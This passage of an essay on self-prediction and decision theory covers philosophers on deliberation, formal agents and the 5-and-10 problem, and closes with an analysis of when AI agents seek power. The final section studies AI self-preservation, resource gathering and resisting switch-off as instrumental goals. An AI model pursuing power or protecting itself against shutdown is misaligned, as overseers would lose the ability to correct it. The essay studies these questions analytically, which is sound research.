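Rabinowicz suggests two other uses for option credences. A low option credence can save effort, because there is little point in thinking hard about an unattractive option you are unlikely to choose. Option credences can also explain why some decisions are unstable. In Death in Damascus, Death is waiting for you in one of two towns, and he is good at predicting where people go. The more you lean towards one town, the more likely it is that he is there, which gives you a reason to prefer the other.

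An all-knowing agent doesn't need to save effort, and its confidence doesn't change. Spohn may be right that knowing it will make the lake is useless to the agent when it chooses. But useless knowledge does no harm, and Rabinowicz asks why a deliberator would have to get rid of it. Foreknowledge would stop the agent from deliberating only if it interfered with the deliberation.

Hájek thinks that the strong thesis also has bizarre consequences. He considers a man who is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If the man can't have a credence about where he will go, he can't have one about whether she will worry either. Deliberators also seem able to compare the probabilities of their options. While the diner is still deliberating, she can judge that she is more likely to order red wine than red wine followed by port,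 and that either is more likely than a shot of petrol. The strong thesis also implies that her credences about what she will order vanish when she starts to deliberate and return when she stops, even though she may have learned nothing that would justify the change.

### Two ways of finding out what you will do

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps of this kind are common. They imagine that Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something new, and she is now thinking it over. Saying that she is 75% confident would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet, like a satnav recalculating its route. If deliberating is a way of updating one's beliefs about what one will do, it should produce similar gaps.

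This would make the gap a matter of speed, so a fast enough thinker could avoid it. Liu and Price think the gap also has a deeper reason, which they take from Richard Moran's work on how people know their own minds. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain today, you try to remember what you believed. If they ask whether you believe it is raining *now*, you look out of the window rather than study your beliefs. Moran thinks decisions are similar. When someone asks what you are going to do now, you normally answer by considering what would be best, rather than by looking for evidence about yourself.

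Liu and Price give the example of a guest at a bed and breakfast who keeps wrongly predicting whether he will order toast the next day. One morning the landlady asks him whether he will have toast, and also whether he *expects* to order it. He can't treat the second question as separate, because he would have to answer it by deciding whether to have toast. Liu and Price conclude that while someone is deliberating about an action, they can't also use evidence about themselves to form a credence about whether they will do it.

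This thesis is much narrower than Levi's slogan suggests. Under it, the guest can still know what he will do *because* he has decided, and his phone can predict his breakfast while he makes up his mind. Liu and Price don't count the phone as part of the agent, because it doesn't share responsibility for the decision, but they accept that someone who uses the word "agent" more broadly could say that the guest and his phone together form an agent that both deliberates and predicts.

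Much of the dispute is about what words like "deliberating" mean. It can mean the whole process from first considering the wine list to ordering, or only the step in which the diner makes up her mind or revises a half-formed intention. Joyce finds option credences throughout the process, including a growing belief that she will order red, which others would call a growing intention. He also says that she may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to order. Liu and Price therefore think that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree, and they seem to be right. Hájek's position is also partly a matter of wording, since he points out that people can have credences without attending to them, and this is compatible with the restricted thesis.

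It is still a real question whether deliberators may *use* evidence about what they will probably do. Vavova describes the crowding-out thesis in these terms in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), her reply to Hájek. She agrees with him that some arguments for the thesis fail, but thinks he overlooks its most plausible version and the best argument for it.

An all-knowing agent can satisfy the restricted thesis if its knowledge that it will make the lake comes from its intention to make it rather than from studying itself. But then it has already made up its mind, so it isn't clear what it would deliberate about.

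### An agent with nothing to work out

Some theists think that God deliberates and that nobody can deliberate while already knowing what they will decide. They conclude that an omniscient being needn't know the results of its current deliberations. Pendergraft argues in *Against deliberation restrictions* that this exception to omniscience is unnecessary, because God has no need to deliberate and because people can deliberate while knowing what they will decide.

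His case for the first claim is short. We weigh alternatives to find out which of them would best achieve our goals. Someone deliberates about a second cup of coffee because she isn't sure whether it would be a good idea. An all-knowing agent is never unsure which option is best, so it has no reason to weigh them. Hájek makes a similar point about ideally rational agents. If they see immediately which options are acceptable, then it is *rationality* that crowds out deliberation, and prediction has nothing to do with it. (Formal agents that can prove what they will do raise a different problem.)

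Bruce Reichenbach argued in 1984 that God can act intentionally without deliberating. David Basinger replied two years later that most theists would not accept a God who never deliberates. He compared two ways God might answer a prayer. God might simply grant it, as a father fetches a glass of water when his son asks, or he might seriously weigh the alternatives first. Basinger thought most theists have the second picture in mind. Pendergraft prefers the first, because a being with a perfect mind shouldn't need to weigh alternatives to see which is better.

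Basinger's other objection was that a God who never deliberates isn't free. Pendergraft reconstructs it as follows:

1. If God doesn't deliberate, there is never a time when he finds two options equally preferable.
2. If there is never such a time, God doesn't choose freely.
3. So if God doesn't deliberate, he doesn't choose freely.

Pendergraft argues against step 2. He imagines that Silas, who is thinking clearly and under no pressure, chooses coffee over water when he has no preference between them. In a second case, Silas chooses coffee when his reasons very slightly favour it. Step 2 seems to depend on a general rule that would make the first choice free and the second unfree, which is hard to believe because his abilities and circumstances are otherwise the same.

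Step 1 looks doubtful as well. An all-knowing agent might find a lake in the eastern valley and a lake in the western valley equally good. It would know this without deliberating, and deliberation wouldn't break the tie.

Pendergraft adds that freedom depends on the ability to weigh options, and that God may have this ability without using it. Patrick Todd objected that the reasons for thinking God doesn't deliberate also imply that he never could. Pendergraft replies that a being might have an ability that it necessarily never uses. This is the weakest part of his case, because it is unclear what having such an ability would mean. But he doesn't need this claim, because he also quotes Swinburne's suggestion that God is free if nothing outside him influences his purposes and he acts only as far as he sees reason to. An agent that sees its reasons at once can be free in this sense.

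Pendergraft's account of why people deliberate may be too narrow. People sometimes weigh options because they don't yet have a settled preference, not because they are ignorant of some fact. Teresa, for example, may have to decide whether she cares more about serving the poor or about opera. An all-knowing agent without a settled preference could also have a reason to deliberate. But it would already know which option it would choose, so it could deliberate only if Pendergraft's second claim is true.

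### Weighing the options when you know the result

Pendergraft's main example is Gavin, one of many plaintiffs in a lawsuit. The defendants offer each plaintiff a settlement in turn, and each must accept or refuse on the spot. Gavin is last. He knows that everyone before him accepted, but they have sworn not to reveal the terms. He has no reason to think he is different from them, so he concludes, correctly, that he will accept too. Then he goes into the room and reads the offer. Pendergraft thinks that nothing prevents Gavin from weighing the offer, even though he already knows he will accept it.

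He explains the case by distinguishing two ways of settling a matter. Gavin settles it *epistemically* when he learns that he will accept, and *practically* when he forms the intention to accept. Practical settling normally comes first, but Gavin settles the matter epistemically first because he had evidence about his decision before he had the facts he needed to make it.

A critic might say that Gavin is only finding out *why* he will accept, not deliberating. Pendergraft answers that Gavin would then have made his choice before he knew what the offer was, which would be strange.

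A more serious objection is that Gavin isn't certain. He would refuse if the terms were outrageous, and perhaps he can deliberate only because he hasn't completely ruled this out. Then his credence in accepting is high but below 1, and his story is a counterexample only to the strong thesis. Pendergraft replies that when we are certain of something and can't deliberate about it, this is because we can't control it. Nobody can deliberate about whether to travel faster than light, or about how to vote if they know that a neuroscientist will control their vote. Gavin controls whether he accepts, and becoming certain of his answer wouldn't change that.

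This seems right. Suppose Gavin had read in an infallible book that he would accept the offer. He still wouldn't know whether it was a good one, so he would have something to think about when he read the terms. The book might be right because he was going to read them and find them fair. So the weak thesis is probably false as well.

But Gavin can deliberate because he knows his answer before he knows the terms, and an all-knowing agent always knows the terms. Pendergraft accepts this. He says that God doesn't need to deliberate if God knows everything, but could be in Gavin's position if some facts about the future are not yet available even to God. His second claim therefore applies to an agent that foresees its choice but lacks some of the relevant facts. An agent that has all the facts might still deliberate to fill a gap in its ranking of the options. It would then have to know which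 option it will prefer before it prefers it. Gavin's case doesn't show that this is possible, because he was waiting for facts rather than for a preference.

### What an agent misses by not deliberating

An agent that acts without deliberating can still act for reasons. A chess master may see at once a move that takes a beginner ten minutes to find, and both play it because it wins the queen. The extra time doesn't make the beginner's move more rational than the master's. In the same way, the all-knowing agent can make the lake because it is better than the desert, without ever having been in doubt.

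People take time over a request because they can't see immediately how much it matters. If God saw this immediately, someone who prayed for a cure would not be taken less seriously because God never weighed her request. God's answer could still depend on her having asked.

Nobody could change an all-knowing agent's mind with a good argument, however, because it would already have taken every argument into account. It also couldn't have any goal that includes being undecided. For example, two friends might want to spend an evening working out together where to live, and value this partly because neither knows what they will decide. An all-knowing agent could have the same conversation and reach the same decision, but it would only be pretending not to know the outcome.

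## What happens when a formal agent can work out its own choice?

A computer program can be certain of its next choice without the infallible book that philosophers had to imagine for a person. A deterministic program always does the same thing in the same circumstances, so its action follows logically from its code and its inputs. If it has a copy of its own code and reasons well enough, it may be able to prove what it is going to do.

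An ideal reasoner can hardly avoid this. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, since it assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth. So a reasoner that lives up to the theory and knows its own program also knows its own action. (The perfect agent here is perfect only in this way. It knows its own program and every logical consequence of what it knows, but it may have no special power.)

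This turns a dispute about the word "deliberate" into a practical problem. Someone who designs such an agent has to specify how it compares its options, even though it can prove it won't take any of them except one.

### AIXI

AIXI, an idealised learner that Marcus Hutter described in 2000, avoids the problem by standing outside its world. It sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could run. For a single decision with nothing observed so far, it chooses the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible:

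Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × *r*(*q*, *a*)

The sum runs over every program *q* that could be running the environment, where ℓ(*q*) is the program's length in bits and *r*(*q*, *a*) is the reward the agent would get from that program by doing *a*. Shorter programs count for more, with a 10-bit program having 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. When AIXI plans several steps ahead, it does the same for sequences of actions and assumes it will keep choosing the best actions.

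Each program receives the action as an input from outside, so AIXI can evaluate every action without calculating how likely it is to take it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

But AIXI doesn't fit into any of the worlds it considers, because a computer could run each of those worlds but no computer could run AIXI. A real machine is part of the world it acts on. Other machines may run copies of it, and people may read its code and predict what it will do. If it models its surroundings in enough detail, the model will include the machine itself.

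### Five dollars or ten

Demski and Garrabrant show what can then go wrong with a very easy choice. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and the program of its tiny universe, which pays it whatever it takes. The agent works like this:

1. It searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10.
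2. If it finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

This looks safe, because taking the 10 really does pay more. But if the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5.

The trouble comes from the meaning of "if" in the agent's proofs. They use the material conditional, the same weak "if" that Dummett's fatalist uses, which is true whenever its "if" clause is false. So when the agent takes the 5, "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get a million dollars" are both true.

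Let S be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". S is true if the agent takes the 5. But the agent hasn't taken the 5 when it starts searching, so it isn't yet clear why it would ever prove S. The explanation is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

### Löb's theorem

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin, as *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts. Gödel had studied a sentence that asserts its own *un*provability, and Henkin asked about sentences that assert that they *are* provable. Löb's theorem concerns any system of proof that is at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic:

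If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for sentences P that it can already prove. We might expect a sensible system to prove this for every P, since it only amounts to trusting its own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When P is a contradiction, Löb's theorem implies that a system that can prove its own consistency can also prove a contradiction.

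The proof uses a sentence L that means "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".

1. If L is provable, the system can prove "if L is provable, then P is true", because that is what L means.
2. If L is provable, the system can also check the proof, and so prove that L is provable.
3. Putting these together, if L is provable, P is provable.
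4. By our assumption, it follows that if L is provable, P is true.
5. But this is L itself, so we have just proved L.
6. L is therefore provable, and by step 4, P is true. The system can carry out all of this reasoning, so it proves P.

Now let P be S, the agent's sentence about the two bills:

1. Suppose S is provable. Then the agent will eventually find a proof in which *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, and will take the 5.
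2. It then gets 5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent can prove this by studying its own program.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
5. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

The agent proves that the 10 would be worth nothing, so it takes the 5, which makes what it proved true. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, so more thinking won't help the agent.

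In the discussion thread *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, one participant is uneasy about the idea that proving something could make it true. But proving S could make it true, because S is about what the agent does and the agent acts on its proofs. The same isn't true of a statement about the weather, since nobody can cause rain by proving that it will rain.

Another possible objection is that the agent is rigged, since it takes the 5 when it finds a proof and the 10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant admit this, and consider a fairer agent that starts with the shortest proofs and takes whichever bill the first proof it finds supports taking. This agent takes the 10, because the genuine proof is very short. But if a much more complicated program runs the universe and pays the same amounts, the genuine proof has to work through the complications. A spurious proof can bypass them,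 so it may be shorter.

The problem doesn't require unlimited computing power either. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited memory and time.

Self-fulfilling proofs can also be useful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. But if FairBot can prove that the copy cooperates, then FairBot cooperates, and so does the copy, because it runs the same program.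 By Löb's theorem, FairBot can therefore prove that the copy cooperates, so both cooperate and each gets 2. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) obtains the same result for a program that checks only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough.

FairBot and the five-and-ten agent both make a sentence true by acting on a proof of it. The five-and-ten agent loses five dollars because it acts on a claim about an option it then doesn't take, not because of Löb's theorem.

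### Defying the proof

One repair is the chicken rule, which is that if you prove you won't do something, you do it.

Suppose an agent with the chicken rule proved "if I take the 10, I get 0". From the universe's program, it can also prove "if I take the 10, I get 10". It can't get both amounts, so it can prove that it won't take the 10. The rule then makes it take the 10, so it has proved something false. Therefore, if its system proves only truths and it searches long enough to find these proofs, it never proves the spurious sentence.

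*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) recommends this kind of defiance for another reason. If an agent takes any action it sees a proof that it will take, an adversary can try to control it by giving it such proofs.

The drawback of the chicken rule is that the agent can't prove what it will do. A programmer who trusts the agent's proof system can reason that the rule will never be triggered and that the agent will take the 10. The agent can't reason this way, because the argument assumes that all the agent's proofs are correct, and Löb's theorem prevents it from proving that. The rule protects the agent by keeping it from knowing its choice, much as nobody could show a correct prediction to the lamp that defied predictions. The rule is also dangerous for an agent whose reasoning might contain a mistake, because if it wrongly "proved" that it wouldn't walk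 off a cliff, it would have to walk off.

Some agents don't need the rule, as a comment on the post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* notes. For example, an agent could look for the best outcome first. It tries to prove "if I take the 5, I get 10", then "if I take the 10, I get 10", and acts on whichever it proves first. If it proved the sentence about the 5, it would take the 5 and get only 5, so the sentence would be false. A system that proves only truths never proves such a sentence, so the agent moves on to the sentence about the 10, proves it easily, and takes the 10. A false "if" clause doesn't mislead the agent, because acting on a sentence makes its "if" clause true.

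But suppose we give this agent the extra premise "I will take the 10", which was true until now. It can immediately prove "if I take the 5, I get 10", because the premise implies that the "if" clause is false. So it takes the 5, which makes the premise false. This agent also chooses well only while it doesn't know what it will choose.

### Trying each option now and then

Agents that use probabilities instead of proofs have a similar problem. To estimate what the 10 is worth, such an agent asks how likely it is to get 10 dollars given that it takes the 10:

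P(gets 10 | takes the 10) = P(gets 10 and takes the 10) / P(takes the 10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the 5, this is 0/0, which has no value.

A little uncertainty makes the fraction well defined, but it may not make the answer sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe a robot that is nearly certain to take the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and a robot with damaged circuits would probably fare badly. So the robot expects going right to end in disaster, and always goes left, even if the right path is better.

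A more promising repair is to make the agent occasionally choose at random, so that it learns what its other options lead to. Researchers call this *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter for the small probability of a random choice. An agent that sometimes takes the 10 will learn that doing so yields 10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as special and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

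In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that explores by taking the 5 once in a hundred times gets 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 on average, only slightly less than the 10 it would get by never exploring. But if exploring carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disastrous choice at each decision, the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand decisions is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploring, because an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action taken as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants a guard that wouldn't steal even if nobody could catch it. A rare random theft might go unpunished, because nobody could have foreseen it. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a policy, the interviewer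 will see this in its code and not hire it.

### Agents that bet on mathematics

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes how these problems affect a more realistic reasoner. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that it hasn't yet proved or refuted. It works like a betting market in which simulated traders bet on the statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Traders who bet badly lose money and influence.

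The post's first obstacle is that nobody observes the results of actions that the agent doesn't take. Imagine a rich trader who wants the agent to take the 5. The trader bets that the agent will get very little if it takes the 10. He has enough money to set the price, so the agent believes the 10 is nearly worthless and takes the 5. The bet is void because the agent didn't take the 10, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same thing next time.

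With exploration, the agent sometimes takes the 10, the trader loses money, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost every time. But suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 100 times the probability that a logical inductor like its own assigned to it taking the 5. It would then get about 105 if it reliably took the 5, and about 10 if it reliably took the 10. When it explores, the prediction is already fixed, so each time the 10 seems worth 5 more than the 5. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 and misses the bonus.

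The other obstacle involves a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that the agent knows and a powerful predictor doesn't. The predictor considers both values equally likely. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a bonus, say 100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. Before anyone knows the bit, the agent's policies are worth:

- Always take the 10: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10.
- Take the 5 if the bit is 0 and the 10 if it is 1: ½ × 5 + ½ × (10 + 100) = 57.5.

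The agent still learns to take the 10 almost always. If it sees a 0, there is no bonus, so the 10 is better. If it sees a 1, it can no longer change what it would have done after a 0. As with the villagers' dam, what the agent would do in one situation affects what it gets in another.

*Updateless decision theory* recommends choosing the policy that looked best before the agent learned the bit. This works for an agent that started with a full set of probabilities and can go back to them. Nobody knows how to do it for a logical inductor, whose beliefs about mathematics have no such starting point. A logically omniscient agent has a similar difficulty if the bit depends on a mathematical fact, because it has always known that fact.

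### Agents that predict themselves

Researchers have also tried to make AIXI part of the world it predicts. Wyeth and Hutter study one version, Joint AIXI, which uses a single predictor for its actions and observations. They prove that the predictor can fail even in a very simple environment where each observation copies the previous action. The failure requires a sequence of actions that no computer could generate, and they don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever produce one. If they adjust the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1, it does learn any deterministic environment. They also think highly of an alternative that uses a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. With this oracle, the agent belongs to the same class of programs as the environments it considers.

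*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of agents that predict themselves. Such an agent considers many possible "universes", each of which specifies the agent's actions and observations. It updates its probabilities for these universes after each of its own actions and each observation. This gives it a *self-model*, which predicts its next action, and an *environment model*, which predicts what it will observe after each possible action.

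When it chooses, the agent puts its self-model aside and looks for the policy that does best according to its environment model. This is close to Spohn's view that people choose the act they like most, however probable it is. (Other agents in the paper plan only a few steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what they will do after that.)

The main theorem about prediction has two conditions:

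- **Grain of truth:** the agent gives some weight to the actual universe, including the agent itself.
- **Grain of uncertainty:** it gives every possible history of actions and observations a probability above 0.

If both conditions hold, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the truth with probability 1. The condition about truth is hard to meet because giving the agent a new hypothesis may change what it does, which also changes the actual universe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that meets the condition despite this circularity.

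Under the uncertainty condition, the agent is not completely certain at any finite time what it will do. The weak version of the claim that deliberation crowds out prediction also requires this of anyone who is choosing, but here the condition serves only to avoid 0/0 in the calculations.

These agents can treat their own choices as evidence. Suppose one of them plays the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, cares only about the current round, and assigns probability *s* to the other player being a copy of itself. Against a copy, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Against an unrelated player, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating. The expected gain from cooperating rather than defecting is therefore *s* − (1 − *s*) = 2*s* − 1, so the agent cooperates when *s* is above ½.

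Suppose *s* starts at 0.3 and the agent thinks an unrelated player who has always defected has an 80% chance of defecting again. Two copies will both defect at first, and each matching move makes it more likely that they are copies. After four rounds, *s* is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8⁴), or about 0.51, so they cooperate from the fifth round on.

When the agent's uncertainty about itself shrinks to zero, the 0/0 problem returns. Meulemans and colleagues handle this by taking a limit over a sequence of slightly uncertain agents, each closer to certainty than the last, and asking what those agents believe about the option they almost never take.

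We can apply this to an agent that becomes certain of taking the 5. Let ε be the shrinking probability that it takes the 10. If the agent always expects to get 10 when it takes the 10, the probability of getting 10 given that it takes the 10 is ε/ε = 1 for every ε above 0, so in the limit taking the 10 is worth 10. If it always expects to get 0, the same calculation gives 0. In both cases the agent ends up certain that it will take the 5 and get 5, so its beliefs about what will happen don't determine what taking the 10 is worth.

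Experience may not settle it either. Meulemans and colleagues discuss ordinary Bayesian agents convinced that any change in their behaviour would be a catastrophe. Such an agent never changes its behaviour, so it never finds out that it is wrong. The researchers define an objectively good choice for their own agents by using a second set of probabilities, which covers the actions an agent never takes and comes from an outside designer or a natural process.

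### Knowing the choice and still comparing

This suggests a more direct repair. The agent can keep what it *will* do separate from what *would* happen if it did something else. It finds where its own choice appears in the universe's program and substitutes each option in turn. The program pays 5 if the choice is 5 and 10 if the choice is 10, so the agent takes the 10.

This agent can easily prove that it will take the 10. The proof implies that "if I take the 5, I get a million dollars" is true as a material conditional, but the agent doesn't use material conditionals to compare the bills. It takes the 10 because 10 is more than 5, and would do so whether or not it had worked out its choice beforehand. So at least in the five-and-ten problem, an agent can know what it will do and still choose by comparing its options.

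Demski and Garrabrant would say that this is too easy, because we can see from outside which part of the program is the agent. An agent inside its world has to work out for itself where it ends and the rest of the world begins, and it may appear in the program more than once.

For example, when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, it has to decide whether to assume that the copy's choice would change with its own. If it holds the copy's choice fixed, defecting is always better by 1. If it assumes both choices change together, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Philosophers have argued for decades about which calculation is right, and their disagreement doesn't depend on whether the agent can predict itself.

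An agent whose program leads it to take the 10 can still evaluate taking the 5, because it only needs to calculate what the rest of the universe does given that choice. It doesn't need a possible world in which the same program behaves differently. No such world exists, because this program taking the 5 is a contradiction, like 7 being even. That is a problem for the usual account of counterfactuals, which takes a statement about what would have happened to be about the possible worlds most like ours. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that most existing accounts of counterfactuals can't help.

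So complete self-knowledge doesn't rule out choice, but it does rule out comparing options by material conditionals, which are all true of any option the agent won't take, or by ordinary conditional probabilities, which are undefined for such an option. People can compare options without either. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, and may think she would have to be blind to do it, but she can still see that taking the $5 would leave her with less money.

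## What does the perfect case show about very capable artificial agents?

A program that takes the $10 bill because 10 is more than 5 has a goal, but it isn't what people picture when they worry about artificial agents. They picture systems that investigate, scheme, pile up money and stop anyone from switching them off. A perfect agent would do very little of this, although it can have goals too. So we can compare it with limited agents to find out which habits come from having goals and which come from having limits. (The perfect agent here is both all-powerful and all-knowing.)

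| What an agent does | What this depends on | Does a perfect agent do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explores | Ignorance | No |
| Searches for plans | Limited computation | No |
| Gathers resources | Limited power | No |
| Protects itself | Power that it could lose | Only if it is contingently all-powerful |
| Makes trade-offs | Ends that logically exclude each other | Yes, if it has such ends |
| Ranks outcomes | No limit | Yes |

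An agent can have some of these limits without the others. AIXI has unlimited computing power, but it doesn't know which environment it is in, so information is still useful to it. An all-knowing agent of ordinary strength has nothing left to learn, but it still needs a spade to dig a canal.

Mises sometimes wrote as if scarce resources were the only reason to act. In a passage from *Human Action* quoted in Mises Wire, the Mises Institute's online magazine, he says that where people have enough of everything, "there is no need for any action." Mill thought much the same about using means. But even economists who follow Mises can separate action from scarcity. *A Formalization of Austrian Economics* (2026) first sets out the structure of action and the ranking of ends, and only then adds scarcity, as a single axiom that at least one agent, at some time, has two different actions available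 that would use the same resource. Economists have good reason to assume scarcity, since without it there would be no economic problem to study, but that doesn't show that an agent with plenty of everything can't act.

A perfect agent would not face trade-offs caused by a lack of money or time, but it would still have to disappoint either Ann or Bob in their race.

### How much is the next step worth?

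Money and information are usually *instrumental* goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with its other goals. We can measure how much a step towards such a goal is worth:

value of a step = best outcome reachable after it − best outcome reachable now

"Reachable now" means reachable with what the agent already has. Suppose an artificial agent wants a lake in the desert. With its current tools, it can dig a pond worth 40 to it. With an excavator, it could make a lake worth 90. If it also had the rights to a river, it could make exactly the lake it wants, worth 100.

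| Step | Best outcome before | Best outcome after | Value of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy an excavator | 40 | 90 | 50 |
| Buy the rights to a river | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| Buy the rights to another river | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An all-powerful agent starts in the position shown in the last row, whatever its goal, because acquiring more can't add to what it can already have. A limited agent can reach that position only if its goal is modest enough and it is sure to succeed. If its river has a 1% chance of drying up and leaving it with nothing, its expected value is 99 instead of 100, so a backup river is worth up to 1.

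An agent's interest in resources doesn't always fade gradually as it becomes more capable, even though the values in the table shrink. Suppose the lake drains away unless the agent controls all ten gates of a dam. The first nine gates are useful only as steps toward controlling all ten. An agent with nine has nearly all the power it needs but still can't have a lake, so the last gate is worth 100 to it.

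Whether an agent takes a step also depends on the resources the step requires. A firm won't use resources worth 5 to gain 1, but an agent that can get the same gain with resources worth 0.1 will. If greater capability reduces the resources a step requires faster than it reduces the step's value, a very capable agent will pursue small gains that people would ignore.

The value of information works the same way, except that we compare what the agent can expect before and after learning something. Suppose only one of two valleys holds water, and the agent can dig only once. A lake is worth 100 and a dry hole is worth 0. If the agent is 60% sure that the water is in the eastern valley, digging there has an expected value of 60. A survey that is always right would raise this to 100, so the survey is worth 40. The same survey is worth 10 to an agent that is 90% sure, 1 to an agent that is 99% sure,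 and nothing to an all-knowing agent. But if a lake were worth 10,000, the survey would be worth 100 even to the agent that is 99% sure.

A less reliable survey can become useless before the agent is certain where the water is. Suppose the survey is right 80% of the time. An agent that is 60% sure should dig wherever the survey points, which gives it an 80% chance of water, so the survey is worth 20. An agent that is already 90% sure should dig in the eastern valley whatever the result. Even if the survey favours the west, the chance that the water is there rises only to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. This survey is therefore worth nothing to the second agent, although that agent would still pay for a better one.

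An instrumental motive therefore needn't be weak in a nearly perfect agent. Such motives all disappear only when nothing could improve the agent's prospects.

### When can we predict that an agent will seek power?

We knew that the agent with the excavator wanted a lake, but designers may not know what an artificial agent will want, so it would be useful to know what it is likely to do whatever its goals are. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental goals, such as staying alive and gathering resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to make this idea precise and to find out how much we can predict from it.

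Tarsney's agents move through a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each choice and each chance event until it reaches a final outcome. At any point, the agent can choose among strategies, and each strategy gives every outcome some probability. Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a *lottery*. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. It always picks the one with the highest expected value.

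Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing them at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, excludes no pattern of preferences, and has zero probability of producing an agent that values every outcome equally. He thinks such an agent would in effect have no final goals and would hardly count as an agent. The ranking model implies the same about an omnipotent agent that ranks every future equally.

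Tarsney then proves two results about an agent with random goals that must choose between two paths:

- If one path offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more, the agent is more likely than not to take it.
- If one path widens the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent takes it with probability 1.

Survival is an example. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so it has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is another, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. (Foresight was a handicap in Chicken because the other driver knew about it and changed his behaviour, so it wasn't free in this sense.)

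The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful is true but uninteresting. Tarsney admits that his proofs are fairly elementary, but he points out that an agent that values a more powerful position will also give something up, or take some risk, to reach it.

The more serious limitation is that most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so counting the options doesn't settle which choice gives more power. Suppose one path leads to outcomes A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second path lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The second path offers more options, but both make B more likely and A less likely than the first path does. An agent will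 take the first path if it prefers A to B and the second if it prefers B to A, so an agent with random goals is equally likely to take either.

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and also predict which one random agents are more likely to choose. His proof uses two kinds of control, which we can illustrate with ten outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or favour one outcome, giving it a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. What the agent can expect depends on how easy it is to please:

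| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Favours one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12, or about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9, or about 0.11 | 3/12, or 0.25 |

To predict what kind of power an agent will seek, we may need to know something about its goals. An agent that would be content with almost any outcome mainly wants protection from disaster, while one that would be content with very few outcomes wants help in getting one of them.

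This problem matters less when the agent has a chance of *absolute* power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No position is better than absolute power for any of his agents, whatever their goals. Absolute power is probably out of reach, but expected value changes smoothly with the lotteries available, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

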